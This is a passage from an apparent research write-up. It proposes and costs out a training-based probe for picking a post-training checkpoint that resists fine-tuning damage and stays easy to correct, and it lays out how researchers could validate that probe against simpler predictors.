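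The difference between B and C is also too small to trust. If a single run of the probe has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 1.9 points with five seeds each, which is larger than C's 1-point lead. B's lead in log-odds is no more reliable, because at an aligned rate of 96%, a change of one percentage point changes the log-odds by 0.26, twice that lead.

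B's advantage over A in resistance is much clearer, at 7 points with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 11. If the developer chose resistance in advance, the rule switches from A to B, as long as B does no worse in chat or agent tasks. If the developer chose correctability in points, the rule keeps A, because the interval for B's 3-point lead includes zero. The rule excludes C in both cases because its static score is 4 points below A's.

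### Cost, and a cheaper version

Three checkpoints, three doses and five seeds make 45 training runs, each followed by a test, whereas static selection needs three tests and no training. The runs are short, so for a small model the testing may well take longer than the training. At 800 items each, the 45 tests produce 36,000 answers, not counting the plain factual questions or any repeats with reasoning off.

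A developer could instead use those answers on the static test, giving each checkpoint 12,000 different items. The standard error of the difference between A and B would fall from about 1.4 points to 0.4, so the developer could tell fairly well whether A's 1-point lead was real.

A two-stage version needs fewer training runs than the full probe. The developer first runs a large static test and stops if one checkpoint leads by more than 2 points. Detecting a 2-point difference reliably at these aligned rates takes about 2,900 items per checkpoint, or fewer if the checkpoints tend to fail on the same items. Otherwise, the developer probes only the tied checkpoints, using the sham and the one dose that matters for the decision. In the example, A and B tie, so the probe takes 20 training runs (two checkpoints × two doses × five seeds) instead of 45, and the developer still chooses B for its resistance.

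This version can miss a good checkpoint because the sturdiest one isn't necessarily among those that tie for first place, as the fragile models that Bakman and colleagues built illustrate. It is a sensible saving when the developer wouldn't accept a much lower static score anyway.

### Testing the probe itself

The example assumes that a checkpoint's response to 40 steps of training helps predict its response to a real update. To test this, researchers would have to probe many checkpoints, give them all a realistic update and check whether the ones that did best on the probe also responded best to the update.

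Public checkpoints are a useful start. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows sycophancy through the training stages of three open model families, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. But few developers release checkpoints from post-training, so the researchers would probably have to make most of their own. They could do 30 post-training runs on models with about a billion weights, changing the amount and variety of the alignment data between runs, and keep three checkpoints from each, for a total of 90 checkpoints and 30 decisions like the one between A, B and C. The full probe would take 1,350 short training runs.

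Separate copies of each checkpoint would then get two different updates. One would imitate a customer's fine-tuning. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports a census that found about 2,700 public models derived from four small open ones. The researchers running the probe could take realistic training recipes from the derived models whose makers documented the data and method. These recipes would not be a random sample of customer fine-tuning, because many people document little. The other update would imitate a developer correcting a different fault, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. This would test whether a checkpoint that easily learns to resist pressure is also easy to correct in other ways.

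The customer's update should be much longer than the dose. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on an unrelated task hardly affects alignment at first, but that the damage can then grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of steps. If it grew at that rate, an update that did 10 points of damage after 400 steps would have done only 0.001 points after 40, so a short dose of unrelated data would not reveal the later damage. The opposing dose avoids this problem by training directly against the behaviour, but resistance to direct pressure may not predict resistance to slow, accidental damage.

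The probe would have to compete with several simpler ways of choosing:

- **The last checkpoint.** This takes no testing at all.
- **A static test with the same budget as the probe.** This shows whether the money would do more good as extra test items.
- **The amount of alignment training.** In *LoX* (2025), attacks succeeded 33% of the time after fine-tuning on a model aligned with 22,500 examples, but only 15% of the time on one aligned with 65,600. Ji and colleagues found the opposite, that models with more alignment training lost it faster, so this predictor needs a test of its own.
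- **Free energy.** *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (2024) proposes this measure, which roughly reflects how many nearby settings of the weights also work well. Researchers can estimate a version of it from pretraining data alone.
- **The alignment version of pass@k.** The evaluator could allow 64 attempts per question.

Predictors like these can fail badly. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 versions of a model with a billion weights and tried to predict which version in each of the 1,225 possible pairs would do better after fine-tuning. Ordinary perplexity was right 33% to 38% of the time, worse than guessing. The best single predictor, which used a few solved examples in the prompt, was right 70% to 77% of the time. Combining five predictors with a trained classifier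 gave about 75%, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.5 by the formula in *LogME* (2021), an earlier work on choosing models for fine-tuning. Pairs with similar results were the hardest to predict. Checkpoints from one run are likely to be similar, so the probe may have to rank mostly hard pairs.

The researchers would record each method's choice in all 30 runs before starting the later updates, and use new test items afterwards. The main result would be

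gain from the probe = aligned rate of the probe's choice after the update − aligned rate of the static test's choice after the same update,

averaged over the 30 runs. They would calculate the same gain over the last checkpoint and over each of the other predictors. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the intervals should come from resampling whole runs, much as Chang and colleagues resampled whole training configurations.

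They should also check whether the probe improves on forecasts made from the static score and the other predictors together, since more predictors don't always give better forecasts. When Kang and colleagues averaged the forecasts from held-out loss and pass@64, R² for their Llama models was 0.94, higher than with either predictor alone. For their Mistral models it was 0.72, lower than the 0.79 from held-out loss alone.

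If the gain varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points, 30 runs are enough to detect an average gain of about 2 points. The researchers could therefore agree in advance to count the probe as a failure if the 95% interval for its gain over the static test lies entirely below 2 points. An interval from −1 to +4 would be inconclusive, and they would need more runs.

The probe would also fail as a practical tool if one of the predictors that need no training did just as well, even if both beat the static test. It would be another bad sign if the change from the static score to the sham score predicted the later result as well as the response did. The probe would then mostly measure how easily any training disturbs a checkpoint, which a developer could learn without the corrective and opposing doses.
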